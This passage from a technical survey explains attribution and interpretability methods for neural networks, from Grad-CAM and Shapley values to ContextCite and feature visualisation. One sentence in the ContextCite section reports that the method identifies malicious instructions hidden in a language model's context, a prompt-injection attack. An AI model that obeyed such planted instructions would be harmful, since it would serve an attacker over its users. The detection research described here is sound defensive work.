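M is the class activation map. It divides the score exactly among the positions of the last convolutional layer, apart from a bias term, which Zhou and colleagues set to zero. They then enlarged the map to the size of the image. Each class has its own weights, so the map changes with the class. For one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part.

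The attribution is exact only back to the last convolutional layer. Each position in that layer draws on a large area of the photograph, but enlarging the grid relies on the assumption that the position represents the patch directly beneath it.

CAM also requires a particular architecture. To use it on standard classifiers, Zhou and colleagues had to replace the fully connected layers at the end with averaging and retrain, which lowered accuracy by 1–2 percentage points in most cases. Their best network, trained only on image labels, located objects in photographs with an error rate of 37.1%, compared with 34.2% for an older network trained on object positions.

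### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need to retrain. If a network has no single weight connecting a channel to a class, one can estimate it from the gradient. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the class logit with respect to every value in the channel and averages it over positions:

wₖ = average over p of ∂f/∂Aₖ(p)

M(p) = ReLU(Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ(p))

For networks that CAM can handle, these weights equal CAM's up to a constant factor. The ReLU keeps only the positive part of the map, because Selvaraju and colleagues expected negative values to belong mostly to other classes. Without it, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the intended class and located objects less accurately.

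Suppose a layer has two channels. One has a value of 4 at the top left, where the image shows a cat, and the other has a value of 4 at the bottom right, where it shows a dog. If the averaged gradients for "cat" are 0.5 and −0.25, the combined map is 2 at the top left and −1 at the bottom right, and the ReLU removes the −1. For "dog", the averaged gradients might be −0.5 and 0.5, which leaves only the bottom right. The channels are the same for both classes, so the weights make the map class-specific.

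The map is coarse. For VGG-16 it has 14 by 14 cells for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell corresponds to a block of 16 by 16 pixels. Enlarging the map makes it look smooth but adds no detail. Using an earlier layer would give a finer grid, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps then became worse at telling classes apart. To recover the detail, they tried *Guided Grad-CAM*, which multiplies the enlarged map by the output of guided backpropagation. Shrikumar and colleagues object that Guided Grad-CAM inherits the faults of guided backpropagation.

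Grad-CAM located objects about as well as CAM, without requiring the network to be retrained. On VGG-16, its localisation error was 56.5% for the network's first guess, against 57.2% for CAM and 61.1% for raw gradients. For the top five guesses, it was slightly worse than CAM, at 46.4% against 45.1%. These figures measure whether the heatmap covers the object, but the network may have used only part of the object to classify the image.

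Averaging the gradient over positions also discards information about where the channel mattered. A channel that influences the score only through the upper half of the image gets a single weight, and Grad-CAM applies that weight everywhere the channel is active. This is how it could highlight animals in the strip that Taimeskhanov and colleagues had blocked. A variant, HiResCAM, avoids the problem by multiplying each activation by the gradient at its own position, so a position with a zero gradient scores zero.

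### Why attention weights are not an attribution

*Transformers*, the architecture behind most current language models and many image models, lack the grid of channels that class activation maps rely on. A transformer divides its input into *tokens*, which are pieces of words or patches of an image, and represents each as a list of numbers. An *attention* layer combines information across tokens. For each token, it computes a set of positive weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average the tokens' *values*, which are further lists of numbers computed from the tokens. Each layer usually does this several times in parallel, in separate *heads*.

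Attention weights score each part of the input, but they don't measure its contribution to the prediction. A weight measures only how much of a token's value the layer takes, not how that value affects the prediction. Suppose a layer gives one token a weight of 0.9 and another a weight of 0.1. If the first token's value would add 1 to the class score at full weight and the second's would add 21, they contribute 0.9 and 2.1, so the second token provides 70% of the score with a tenth of the attention.

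The dispute over attention as explanation began with older recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and then apply a single attention layer. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared the attention weights with the gradients for each word. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order, averaged 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for newsgroup posts. In a simpler network that did not mix information between words before the attention layer, the correlation for film reviews was about 0.65. Mixing is a plausible reason for the difference, because the weight on one word's position may reflect information from its neighbours.

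Jain and Wallace also looked for different attention weights that left the prediction unchanged, and usually found them. For one negative review, the network attended strongly to "waste". When they moved the attention to other words, including "was", the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01. A reader would draw different conclusions from the two attention heatmaps.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the second argument. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one, so finding another does not make the original false. They noted that some of the tasks barely needed attention. Replacing the learned weights with equal weights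 on one set of news articles lowered the F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, only from 0.964 to 0.960.

Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether a recurrent network's attention weights carried useful information by giving them to a simpler model that looked at each word separately. When detecting diabetes from hospital discharge summaries, the simpler model had an F1 score of 0.753 with these weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with equal weights. It scored only 0.503 with weights from a network they had trained to make similar predictions with different attention. On the anaemia task, however, the alternative weights worked as well as the originals.

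These results show that attention can pick out informative words, but not that it measures what each word contributed. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions why anyone who wants faithful scores for the input should prefer attention to methods designed to produce them. That objection seems right for attribution, but attention weights remain useful for studying where a network moves information, and they can form part of an attribution. Grad-SAM, as *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes it, multiplies each attention weight by the positive part of its gradient, so a large weight with no effect on the output adds nothing to the score.

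Transformers pose the further problem of combining many attention layers. *Attention rollout* does this by multiplying together (A + I)/2 for each layer, where A is the layer's attention matrix and I is the identity matrix (Sarpong and Commey). Adding I accounts for the connections that carry each token forward unchanged. The formula does not depend on the class, so it produces the same map for "cat" as for "dog". It also leaves out everything the network does to the tokens between the attention layers.

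### Relevance rules for transformers

LRP takes the whole network into account, but two parts of a transformer do not fit its rules. One is the attention layer, whose weights depend on the input, so it multiplies quantities that both come from the tokens. The other is *layer normalisation*, which subtracts the mean of a token's numbers and divides by their standard deviation.

Normalisation makes relevance disappear because multiplying all of a token's values by the same positive factor leaves the normalised result unchanged. Any score computed from that result therefore has zero slope in the direction of those values, so gradient times input sums to zero over the token, however high the score is.

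Chefer, Gur and Wolf extended LRP to vision transformers in 2021. According to *Attention Guided CAM* (Leem and Seo, 2024), the extension added rules for the matrix products in attention, for the skip connections that carry tokens past a layer, and for GELU, a smooth alternative to the ReLU. The resulting maps depend on the class, unlike those from attention rollout. Leem and Seo, who were proposing a competing method, criticise the maps for highlighting scattered parts of an object and for bright spots in uniform backgrounds where the softmax function exaggerates the largest attention scores.

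Later methods restore conservation more directly. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes a 2022 approach by Ali and colleagues that holds the attention weights and normalisation statistics fixed at their values for the given input. The attention and normalisation layers then become linear, so the ordinary rules apply. In the two-token example above, the relevance splits 30% to 70%, following the contributions rather than the attention weights.

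If the attention weights are held fixed, the explanation covers what the network did with the tokens it attended to, but not why it attended to them. A word like "not" may then receive too little relevance if it matters mainly by redirecting attention. AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) also propagates relevance back through the softmax and the calculation that produces the attention weights.

*Playing the Network Backward* keeps the attention weights fixed. It treats the backward pass as a game between two players who choose a route through the network, and derives new versions of the alpha-beta rule by changing the game. On a standard vision transformer, ViT-B/16, one of these versions placed more of its relevance on the labelled object than any method it was compared with, including those made for transformers. Its localisation score was 0.711, which fell to 0.624 when the method used the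 full gradient through the attention layers instead of fixed attention weights. As with Grad-CAM, good localisation does not show that the network relied on the whole object. DAVE, another 2026 method, averages maps over transformed copies of the image to remove a grid pattern caused by dividing the image into patches.

### Grad-CAM on vision transformers

Many researchers have instead kept using Grad-CAM. To apply it to a vision transformer, they must decide what should replace the convolutional channels. The tokens come from patches in a known order, so they can be arranged back into a grid, but a transformer holds several sets of numbers for each token, and any of them could serve as the map. Researchers must also pick a layer, decide how to combine the attention heads, and choose which tokens' gradients to average.

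Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, counted well over 100 plausible versions of Grad-CAM for ViT-B/16 alone. They computed many of them for one correctly classified photograph of a terrier. Some maps covered the dog, others highlighted its surroundings, and some looked almost like a negative of the expected map. Maps from the final layer could be nearly blank, because the classifier uses only the class token there and the gradients for the image patches vanish.

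They then read 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers, and found that most did not fully explain how they had adapted it:

| What the paper cited or explained | Papers |
|---|---|
| Only methods designed for convolutional networks | 101 |
| A justification of its own, or earlier work whose adaptation it used | 26 |
| Work that justified an adaptation, without saying whether it used it | 18 |
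| Only a software repository | 17 |
| No earlier work on Grad-CAM | 13 |

The 26 papers in the second row contained 13 different adaptations, so even the researchers who explained their choices had not settled on one method. Of the 175 papers, 135 used the heatmaps only as illustrations. Another 23 made Grad-CAM part of a larger system, and 17 used it for quantitative evaluation, where an unreported choice could change the results as well as the heatmap.

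The sample came from a single search in April 2026, limited to two collections of conference papers and one journal, so the percentages may not hold for the whole literature. Wall and colleagues found that readers often cannot tell which calculation produced a heatmap, and that authors could have chosen, even unintentionally, the version that looked most convincing. Wall and colleagues did not test whether the published heatmaps were unfaithful. They ask authors to report the layer, the set of numbers used as the map, the target of the gradient and how they combined heads and tokens, but do not name a correct version.

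## Model-agnostic methods: occlusion, LIME and Shapley values

Grad-CAM needed adapting to transformers because it uses values from inside the network. Model-agnostic methods avoid this problem because they use only the model's inputs and outputs. However, they often need to run the model hundreds or thousands of times, while a raw gradient needs one backward pass.

Most of these methods estimate what the model would do without some of its features. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, describe 26 explanation methods this way and sort them by three choices: how to remove a feature, which output to measure, and how to turn the measurements into an explanation. The choices are independent, so Covert and colleagues could recombine them into more than 60 new methods. A network usually needs a number for every feature, so "removing" a feature generally means replacing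 its value.

### Occlusion and RISE

*Occlusion* replaces one feature at a time with its baseline value and records how far the output falls:

aᵢ = f(x) − f(x with feature i at its baseline)

For an image, the feature is usually a square patch that slides across the picture. The version that *RISE* uses for comparison has a patch 64 pixels wide that moves 8 pixels at a time. An image of 224 by 224 pixels then has 441 patch positions, and the model must run once for each.

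In the running example, f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, 2·x₁ + x₂), occlusion gives attributions of (0, 0) at (1, 1), because either input alone keeps the output at its maximum of 1. Similarly, a classifier's score for "sheep" could stay high when only one of two sheep in a photograph is occluded.

RISE hides many parts of the image at once, in random combinations. It starts with a grid of 7 by 7 cells and keeps each cell with probability ½. It then enlarges the grid to the size of the image with smooth transitions between cells, shifts it by a random amount and multiplies the image by it. Smooth masks avoid adding sharp edges to the picture. Choosing each pixel separately would need far more samples, and scattered small changes can also alter a network's output in misleading ways. With N masks, the score of pixel p is

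aₚ = 1/(N·m) · Σₖ f(x ⊙ Mₖ) · Mₖ(p)

Here Mₖ(p) is the value of mask k at pixel p, m is the average mask value, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The result estimates the model's average output over the masks that keep pixel p. RISE used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for the deeper ResNet-50, but sampling still made some maps noisy.

In the running example, the output is 1 whenever at least one of the two cues is left unmasked. RISE masks the cues independently and therefore gives them scores of (1, 1). A third feature with no influence would score 0.75, the overall average output, rather than 0, so only differences between scores are informative. The scores also do not satisfy completeness.

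RISE maps can still reveal specific mistakes. When ResNet-50 detected a cow in a photograph of several sheep, the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. RISE can also explain a caption by measuring the probability of a word, such as "carriage", instead of a class. The masked photographs are off-distribution, though, which makes the maps harder to interpret.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed *Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations* (LIME), which fits a surrogate model around one prediction. The surrogate can use features that are easier for people to understand than the network's own inputs. For a text classifier that works with embeddings, these features can be the presence or absence of each word. For images, LIME uses *superpixels*, which are connected patches of similar pixels.

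The procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the input into words or superpixels, and write it as a list of ones, one for each part.
2. Switch off random subsets of the parts, by deleting words or turning superpixels grey.
3. Run the model on each altered input and record its output.
4. Give each altered input a weight according to its closeness to the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the output from which parts are on, using at most K parts.

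The coefficients of the linear model are the attributions. If z lists which parts are on and f(z) is the model's output for that altered input, the fit minimises

Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

The surrogate is g, D measures the distance from the original input x, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Finding the best K parts exactly takes too much computation, so LIME selects K parts with *LASSO*, a form of regression that pushes many coefficients to zero, and then refits the coefficients for those parts alone.

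Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. In one explanation, the important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. This explanation was credible because "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

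The result depends on σ, as the running example shows. Suppose each of the four combinations of cues appears equally often and D is the straight-line distance. The original input gets a weight of 1, inputs missing one cue get q = exp(−1/σ²), and the input missing both gets q². Solving the weighted regression gives both cues a coefficient of q/(1 + q):

| Width σ | Weight with one cue off | Weight with both off | Coefficient of each cue |
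|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.0003 | 0.018 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.135 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 0.779 | 0.607 | 0.438 |
| 5 | 0.961 | 0.923 | 0.490 |

With a narrow width, almost all the weight goes to inputs with at least one cue present, where the output is constant. The coefficients are then close to 0, as with occlusion. As the width grows, the input with both cues absent gets more weight and the coefficients approach ½. A linear surrogate still can't match all four outputs. In the limit, the surrogate is 0.25 + 0.5·z₁ + 0.5·z₂, which predicts 1.25 for the original input when the true output is 1.

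Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no sparse linear model that fits the network well if it is highly nonlinear even near the input. They suggest measuring the fit on the sampled inputs and showing it to the user. The choice of input parts also limits what LIME can explain. If a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, switching superpixels on and off will not reveal the reason.

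Random sampling is another source of variation. Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021), in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, list it as a general weakness of model-agnostic methods, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in fitting LIME. Using more samples reduces the variation but does not settle the choice of σ, and it takes longer. In 2016, explaining one prediction of the Inception image network took about ten minutes, while explaining a prediction of a forest of 1,000 decision trees with 5,000 samples took under three seconds on a laptop.

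### Anchors and counterfactuals

In 2018 the inventors of LIME proposed *anchors*, which explain a prediction with an if-then rule instead of a list of scores. An anchor is a set of conditions that the input meets and that usually keeps the prediction the same when the rest of the input changes. Its *precision* is how often altered inputs that meet the conditions get the same prediction, and its *coverage* is the share of all inputs that meet them. The method looks for a rule that reaches a chosen precision, such as 95%, with as much coverage as possible.

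Suppose that an output of 1 in the running example means "class present" and that the four combinations of cues are equally likely. The rules "if x₁ is on, then present" and "if x₂ is on, then present" each have a precision of 100% and a coverage of 50%. Requiring both cues keeps the precision at 100% but halves the coverage. The two shorter rules show that either cue is sufficient, which a pair of scores cannot show. But the precision depends on how the method generates altered inputs, so the same precision is not guaranteed on real inputs.

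A *counterfactual explanation* gives a small change to the input that would change the prediction, for example "you would have received the loan if your income had been 5,000 higher". Carrillo and colleagues point out that this can help people who want to reverse an unfavourable decision. If the class in the running example requires an output of at least 0.5, the nearest counterfactual to (1, 1) is just past (0, 0.5), with the first cue gone and the second halved. A different measure of distance could give a different counterfactual, and a person may not be able to make the smallest change.

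### Shapley values

Occlusion measures what each feature adds when all the others are present. Starting with every feature absent and adding them one at a time would instead give all the credit in the running example to the first cue added.

The *Shapley value* averages a feature's contribution over every possible order in which the features can be added. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among the players of a game. *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* traces its use in machine learning to Štrumbelj and Kononenko in 2010, and its wide adoption to *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), in which Lundberg and Lee called their version SHAP.

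A *coalition* S is a set of features that are present. Write v(S) for the model's output when only those features are present, and d for the total number of features. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every coalition S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The bracket is what feature i adds to the coalition. The factor in front is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

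For the running example, with absent cues set to 0, this gives

φ₁ = ½ · [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ · [v({1, 2}) − v({2})] = ½ · (1 − 0) + ½ · (1 − 1) = ½

The second cue also gets ½. The scores satisfy completeness because the contributions in each order add up to the total change, and averaging over the orders preserves that total.

Integrated gradients gave (2/3, 1/3) for the same input and baseline. The results differ because the Shapley calculation only uses inputs where each cue is fully on or fully off. At those four points, the function is "x₁ or x₂", so its values don't show that x₁ has twice the weight of x₂. Occlusion, RISE and LIME also give the cues equal scores here, for the same reason.

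The Shapley formula requires the model's output for all 2^d coalitions of d features. Each feature can join 2^(d−1) coalitions of the others, and the formula compares the output with and without the feature for each one. For a general model, one coalition's output can't be deduced from the others. Ten features therefore require 1,024 outputs, and twenty require about a million. An image divided into 7 by 7 regions, as in RISE, would require about 563 trillion.

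### Estimating Shapley values by regression

One way to reduce the cost is to sample some of the orders. Lundberg and Lee proposed KernelSHAP, which instead finds Shapley values by fitting a linear surrogate to the outputs for different coalitions. It minimises

Σ π(S) · [v(S) − φ₀ − Σ φᵢ]², with π(S) = (d − 1) / (C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|))

The inner sum covers the features in S, and C(d, |S|) is the number of coalitions of size |S|. The weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, so the surrogate must match the model exactly at both. This sets φ₀ to v(∅) and guarantees completeness.

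In the running example, φ₀ is therefore 0 and the two scores must add up to 1. The other two coalitions each have an output of 1 and a weight of ½, so the regression minimises ½ · (1 − φ₁)² + ½ · (1 − φ₂)². The solution is again (½, ½).

KernelSHAP resembles LIME but weights its samples differently. LIME gives an altered input less weight the further it is from the original, whereas KernelSHAP gives the most weight to the smallest and largest coalitions. With ten features, a coalition of one or nine has a weight of 0.1, which is 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. These coalitions show a feature's effect when almost all the others are absent or almost all are present. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) places KernelSHAP in a general framework where the surrogate, the way of altering inputs and the measure of error determine the explanation.

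If the regression includes every coalition, it returns the exact Shapley values but takes as much computation as the original formula. Using only a sample of coalitions reduces the computation. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compares regression with averaging over sampled orders. Regression gave much more accurate estimates for a decision tree that used ten features and for one that used only 3 of 100.

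Other versions of SHAP save time by using the model's internal structure. Deep SHAP, for example, uses DeepLIFT's multipliers to pass contributions back through a network, with the average input as the reference. It is faster than KernelSHAP but is not model-agnostic.

### What "absent" means

Setting an absent cue to 0 is reasonable when 0 means that the cue is not there. For a patient's age or weight, SHAP usually averages over values from a dataset. There are two main ways to do this:

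- The *interventional* expectation keeps the present features at their values and fills in the absent ones from the dataset, whether or not the combination is realistic: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].
- The *conditional* expectation uses only cases that match the present features: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

In both cases the scores explain how the prediction differs from the average prediction, so they depend on the population. Suppose f = x₁ + x₂, the features are independent, and each is either 1 or 2. If 90% of people have x₁ = 2 but only 10% have x₂ = 2, the scores for (2, 2) are 0.1 and 0.9, although both features have the same coefficient. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend this result because the more unusual value does more to explain why the prediction is unusual.

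The two expectations agree when the features are independent, as Sarpong and Commey note, but can differ when the features are correlated. If a model uses age and weight, the interventional expectation may combine a toddler's age with an adult's weight. The conditional expectation avoids such combinations, but it also uses the age as information about the weight.

Janzing and colleagues show the effect with two binary features that are always equal, each being 0 or 1 half the time. Their model is f = x₁, which ignores x₂. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is ½, so there is ½ to divide. Under the conditional expectation, learning that x₂ = 1 reveals that x₁ = 1, which raises the expected output from ½ to 1. The unused feature therefore gets half the credit. The table adds two other models that give the same output as f = x₁ on all the data:

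| Model | Interventional scores | Conditional scores |
|---|---|---|
| f = x₁ | (½, 0) | (¼, ¼) |
| f = x₂ | (0, ½) | (¼, ¼) |
| f = ½·x₁ + ½·x₂ | (¼, ¼) | (¼, ¼) |

The interventional scores correctly distinguish the models, but computing them requires running the models on inputs such as (1, 0) that never occur. The conditional scores are based on realistic inputs but cannot show which feature a model uses.

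Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, then assumed that the features were independent to make the calculation practical. This in effect approximated the conditional expectations with interventional ones. Janzing and colleagues argue that interventional expectations are the right definition, so estimating the conditional expectation more accurately makes the explanation worse. They reason that a program's inputs cause its output, however age and weight are causally related in the world, and that someone can change one input while leaving the rest alone.

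*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice between interventional and conditional scores should depend on the purpose. Interventional scores better serve applicants who want to know why a model made a prediction, and were more effective for changing that prediction. For scientific discovery, conditional scores recovered more of the genes that mattered when the model was sparse, since such a model may pick one of several correlated genes and ignore the rest. Interventional scores did better when the model spread its weights over correlated genes.

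*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) objects to both choices, because conditional scores require a further model of how the features are related and interventional scores depend on off-distribution inputs. It also describes an argument for giving credit to a feature the model doesn't use. A model could reproduce redlining, in which lenders discriminated by neighbourhood, by using location as a proxy for race without having race as an input. A conditional score for race could help reveal this.

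*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third option, which is to estimate what would happen if someone intervened in the world to set the present features to their values. A feature can then also get credit for affecting the prediction indirectly, through other features. This requires knowledge of the causal relations between features, which interventional scores don't need because they measure only the model's own behaviour. Interventional scores seem best for explaining what a particular model used, provided that they don't mainly reflect its behaviour on unrealistic feature combinations.

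### Permutation importance and partial dependence

Attributions for single predictions can miss features that matter across a dataset. Molnar, in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, therefore distinguishes LIME and Shapley values from global tools such as *permutation importance*. This method shuffles one feature's values among the examples, which breaks the feature's connection with the outcome, and measures how much the prediction error rises. The error rises if the model relied on that feature. Packt's *Interpretable Machine Learning with Python* notes that the calculation also works on data the model did not see in training.

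In the running example, suppose each cue is independently on or off with probability ½ and the model makes no errors. Shuffling x₁ changes the output only when x₂ is off and x₁ gets a different value, which happens a quarter of the time. The error rises from 0 to 25%, and shuffling x₂ has the same effect. Occlusion gave both cues zero at (1, 1), but shuffling gives them a positive global importance because it also covers inputs where the other cue is off.

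A *partial dependence plot* shows how a model's average prediction changes as one feature varies. Each point on the curve is the average output when that feature is set to the same value in every example. In the running example, the curve for x₁ rises from 0.5 at x₁ = 0 to 1 at x₁ = 0.5, then stays flat. The average hides two different patterns, because the output is always 1 when x₂ is on but rises from 0 to 1 when x₂ is off.

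*Individual conditional expectation* plots draw a separate line for each example, which would reveal both patterns. They can also reveal effects that cancel out, such as those of a drug that helps half of patients and harms the rest. Correlated features are a problem for both kinds of plot, because changing one feature alone can create unrealistic examples. Carrillo and colleagues describe an alternative, *accumulated local effects*, which reduces this problem by adding up differences in prediction over small changes to the feature, using examples whose values are already close by.

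### Attributing an answer to passages of its context

A language model often answers a question using documents placed in its *context*, the text it receives before responding. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applied the on-off approach to find which passages led to a particular answer. The method is close to LIME with sentences as features, but it does not weight samples by their closeness to the original context.

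ContextCite keeps the question and the original answer fixed. It deletes a random set of sentences, half of them on average, and computes the probability p that the model would give the same answer from the remaining sentences. After repeating this with other random deletions, it fits a LASSO regression that predicts log(p/(1 − p)) from which sentences were present. This transformation suits a linear model because, unlike a probability, it has no upper or lower limit. Each sentence's coefficient is its attribution. The same calculation can explain a single statement within a longer answer.

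Each deletion requires one run of the model to score the existing answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used between 32 and 256 runs. In one example, 32 runs were enough to attribute an answer about the weather in Antarctica to two main sentences out of 98. *Leave-one-out*, the equivalent of occlusion, would have needed one run per sentence, and exact Shapley values would have needed 2^98 coalitions. ContextCite needs so few runs because an answer usually depends on only a handful of sentences, so most coefficients should be zero.

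With 32 runs, ContextCite generally matched or outperformed leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity at finding sentences whose removal made the answer less likely. Attention weights came close on the model Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. In tests where malicious instructions hidden in the context had changed the answer, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential passage more than 95% of the time.

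ContextCite looks for passages that caused the model to make a statement, whereas an ordinary citation points to a passage that supports the statement. If the model answered as it did because it misread a sentence, that sentence should get a high score even though it does not support the answer.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) describes later methods such as AttriBoT (2024), which approximates leave-one-out with less computation, and TracLLM (2025), which combines leave-one-out scores with a search designed for long contexts. TokenShapley (2025) scores individual tokens with a Shapley-style calculation, but it uses the model's internal values, so it is not model-agnostic.

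Trinh and colleagues tested all four methods on information that a model had already learned. They trained three open models further on a collection of cybersecurity texts, then asked them 1,987 questions. Each question came with three passages from those texts and three from a collection not used in that training. The similarity between passage rankings before and after the extra training ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, on a measure that equals 1 for identical rankings and gives more weight to the top places. Scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM tended to fall after the training, while those from TokenShapley changed only slightly.

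The running example suggests why this happens. Let x₁ stand for a passage that states a fact, and x₂ for the same fact stored in the model's weights. Deleting text can set x₁ to 0 but can't change x₂. If x₂ is always 1, the passage never changes the output, so occlusion, LIME and Shapley values all give it a score of zero.

Trinh and colleagues regard this as unfaithful attribution, because a passage containing relevant evidence can appear unimportant. But ContextCite measures whether the text changed the response, so a score of zero is correct when it did not. Cohen-Wang and colleagues explicitly want the method to attribute nothing to the context when the model relies on what it learned in training. The practical danger is reading a low score as proof that a passage is irrelevant. When Trinh and colleagues adapted the scores to identify which passages came from the training texts, the best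 method was correct 52% of the time, which is close to guessing.

Trinh and colleagues also found no single best method. On Llama-3-8B, ContextCite predicted the effect of random deletions better than TracLLM, with a rank correlation of 0.97 against 0.64 on one set of questions. ContextCite has an advantage on this measure because it closely matches what the method's regression is fitted to predict. On the cybersecurity questions, they instead measured whether the highest-ranked passage was both necessary and sufficient for a correct answer, and TracLLM scored 0.61 against ContextCite's 0.38.

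## Visualising what a unit responds to

The methods described so far start from a given input and score its parts. Feature visualisation instead starts from a unit inside the network and looks for an input that activates it strongly.

### Activation maximisation

Most feature visualisations come from *activation maximisation*, which Erhan and colleagues introduced in 2009. It uses the same kind of gradient as a saliency map, but to change the image:

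1. Start from an image of random noise.
2. Run the image through the network and record the activation a of the chosen unit.
3. Compute the gradient of a with respect to every pixel.
4. Move each pixel a small step in the direction that raises a.
5. Repeat from step 2.

With a step size of η, each round replaces the image x with

x + η · ∂a/∂x

Optimisation adjusts the input image to maximise a target and leaves the network's weights fixed. Each image in *Feature Visualization* took 2,560 optimisation steps. The target can be a single neuron, a whole channel or the logit of a class. Maximising a class's probability instead of its logit gave worse images.

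In the running example, f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, 2·x₁ + x₂), the gradient at (0, 0) is (2, 1), so the procedure raises the first cue twice as fast as the second. With small steps, it stops near (0.4, 0.2), where the output reaches its ceiling and the gradient becomes zero. If it starts from (0.9, 0.9), it does not move. Both endpoints give the maximum output of 1, so the starting point determines which one a person sees.

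On an image classifier, this procedure mostly produces noise. The activation becomes very high, but the image fills with *high-frequency* patterns, which change from one pixel to the next. Only a tiny fraction of possible pixel combinations resemble photographs, and nothing in the procedure favours them. The patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that mislead a network.

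According to *Feature Visualization*, an important part of the cause seems to be the way many networks shrink an image as it passes through the layers. A filter that is three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time covers every second pixel twice and the pixels in between once. The pixels it covers twice tend to get larger gradients, so the gradient has a checkerboard pattern, and repeated optimisation steps build that pattern into the image.

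### Suppressing the noise

One remedy is to subtract a penalty for roughness and maximise a(x) − λ·R(x), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A common choice for R measures the differences between neighbouring pixels. If R adds up the squared differences, a row with values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a penalty of 3, while the row 0, 0, 1, 1, which contains a single edge, has a penalty of 1. A uniform row has a penalty of 0, so the method also discourages the edges of real objects. Blurring the image after every step has a similar effect and the same drawback. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image while preserving strong edges, does slightly better.

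Another remedy is to shift, rotate or resize the image at random before each step. A fine pattern may activate the unit only when it lines up exactly with the network's filters, so a shift of one pixel can destroy its effect, while an eye or a wheel still activates the unit. *Feature Visualization* moved the image by up to 16 pixels, enlarged or shrank it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and then moved it again by up to 8 pixels. Even small random changes suppressed much of the noise.

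The third remedy, *Fourier parameterisation*, changes what the procedure adjusts. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that span the picture to fine ones that alternate between neighbouring pixels. Instead of adjusting pixels, the procedure adjusts a number zₖ for each wave k, and the wave's strength in the image is wₖ·zₖ. The weights wₖ are larger for broad waves, as they are in natural images. If gₖ is the gradient with respect to the wave's strength, an ordinary gradient step changes zₖ by η·wₖ·gₖ, and therefore changes the strength by

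η · wₖ² · gₖ

For the same gradient, a wave with ten times the weight changes a hundred times as fast. Broad shapes form first, and fine patterns appear only if the gradient consistently points towards them. *Feature Visualization* also separates the colour channels, which are strongly correlated in photographs.

In principle, changing the coordinates alters only the path the search takes, not which images are best, but the path matters in practice because the search stops long before it converges. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the new coordinates only speed up the search or also lead it to different images.

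### Borrowing from real images

Stronger constraints use information from real photographs. A *learned prior* is a second model trained to produce realistic images. The procedure searches only among the images this model can generate. The results can look like photographs, but it is unclear which parts reflect the network under study and which come from the generator. If the generator produces mostly faces, a face in the picture is weak evidence that the unit responds to faces.

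Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, wanted to visualise features without a generator, but Fourier parameterisation failed on newer networks no matter how many random transformations they added. They averaged the spectra of visualisations for all 1,000 ImageNet classes in a vision transformer and found far more high-frequency energy than in photographs. They had not seen this problem in older networks such as VGG.

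MACO, a method by Fel and colleagues, treats an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (which determines where its peaks fall). It sets the magnitudes to their averages over a large set of photographs and optimises only the phases, so it can't add extra high-frequency energy, though it can still move fine patterns around. They chose to optimise the phases because people rely mainly on phase to recognise objects.

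MACO's images were easier for other networks to recognise. VGG-16 gave the intended label to 90% of the images MACO made from a ResNet classifier, compared with 20% of those made with Fourier parameterisation. In an experiment with 174 people, seeing MACO's images helped participants predict which of two partly covered photographs would activate a unit more, while seeing the Fourier images did not help significantly more than seeing none.

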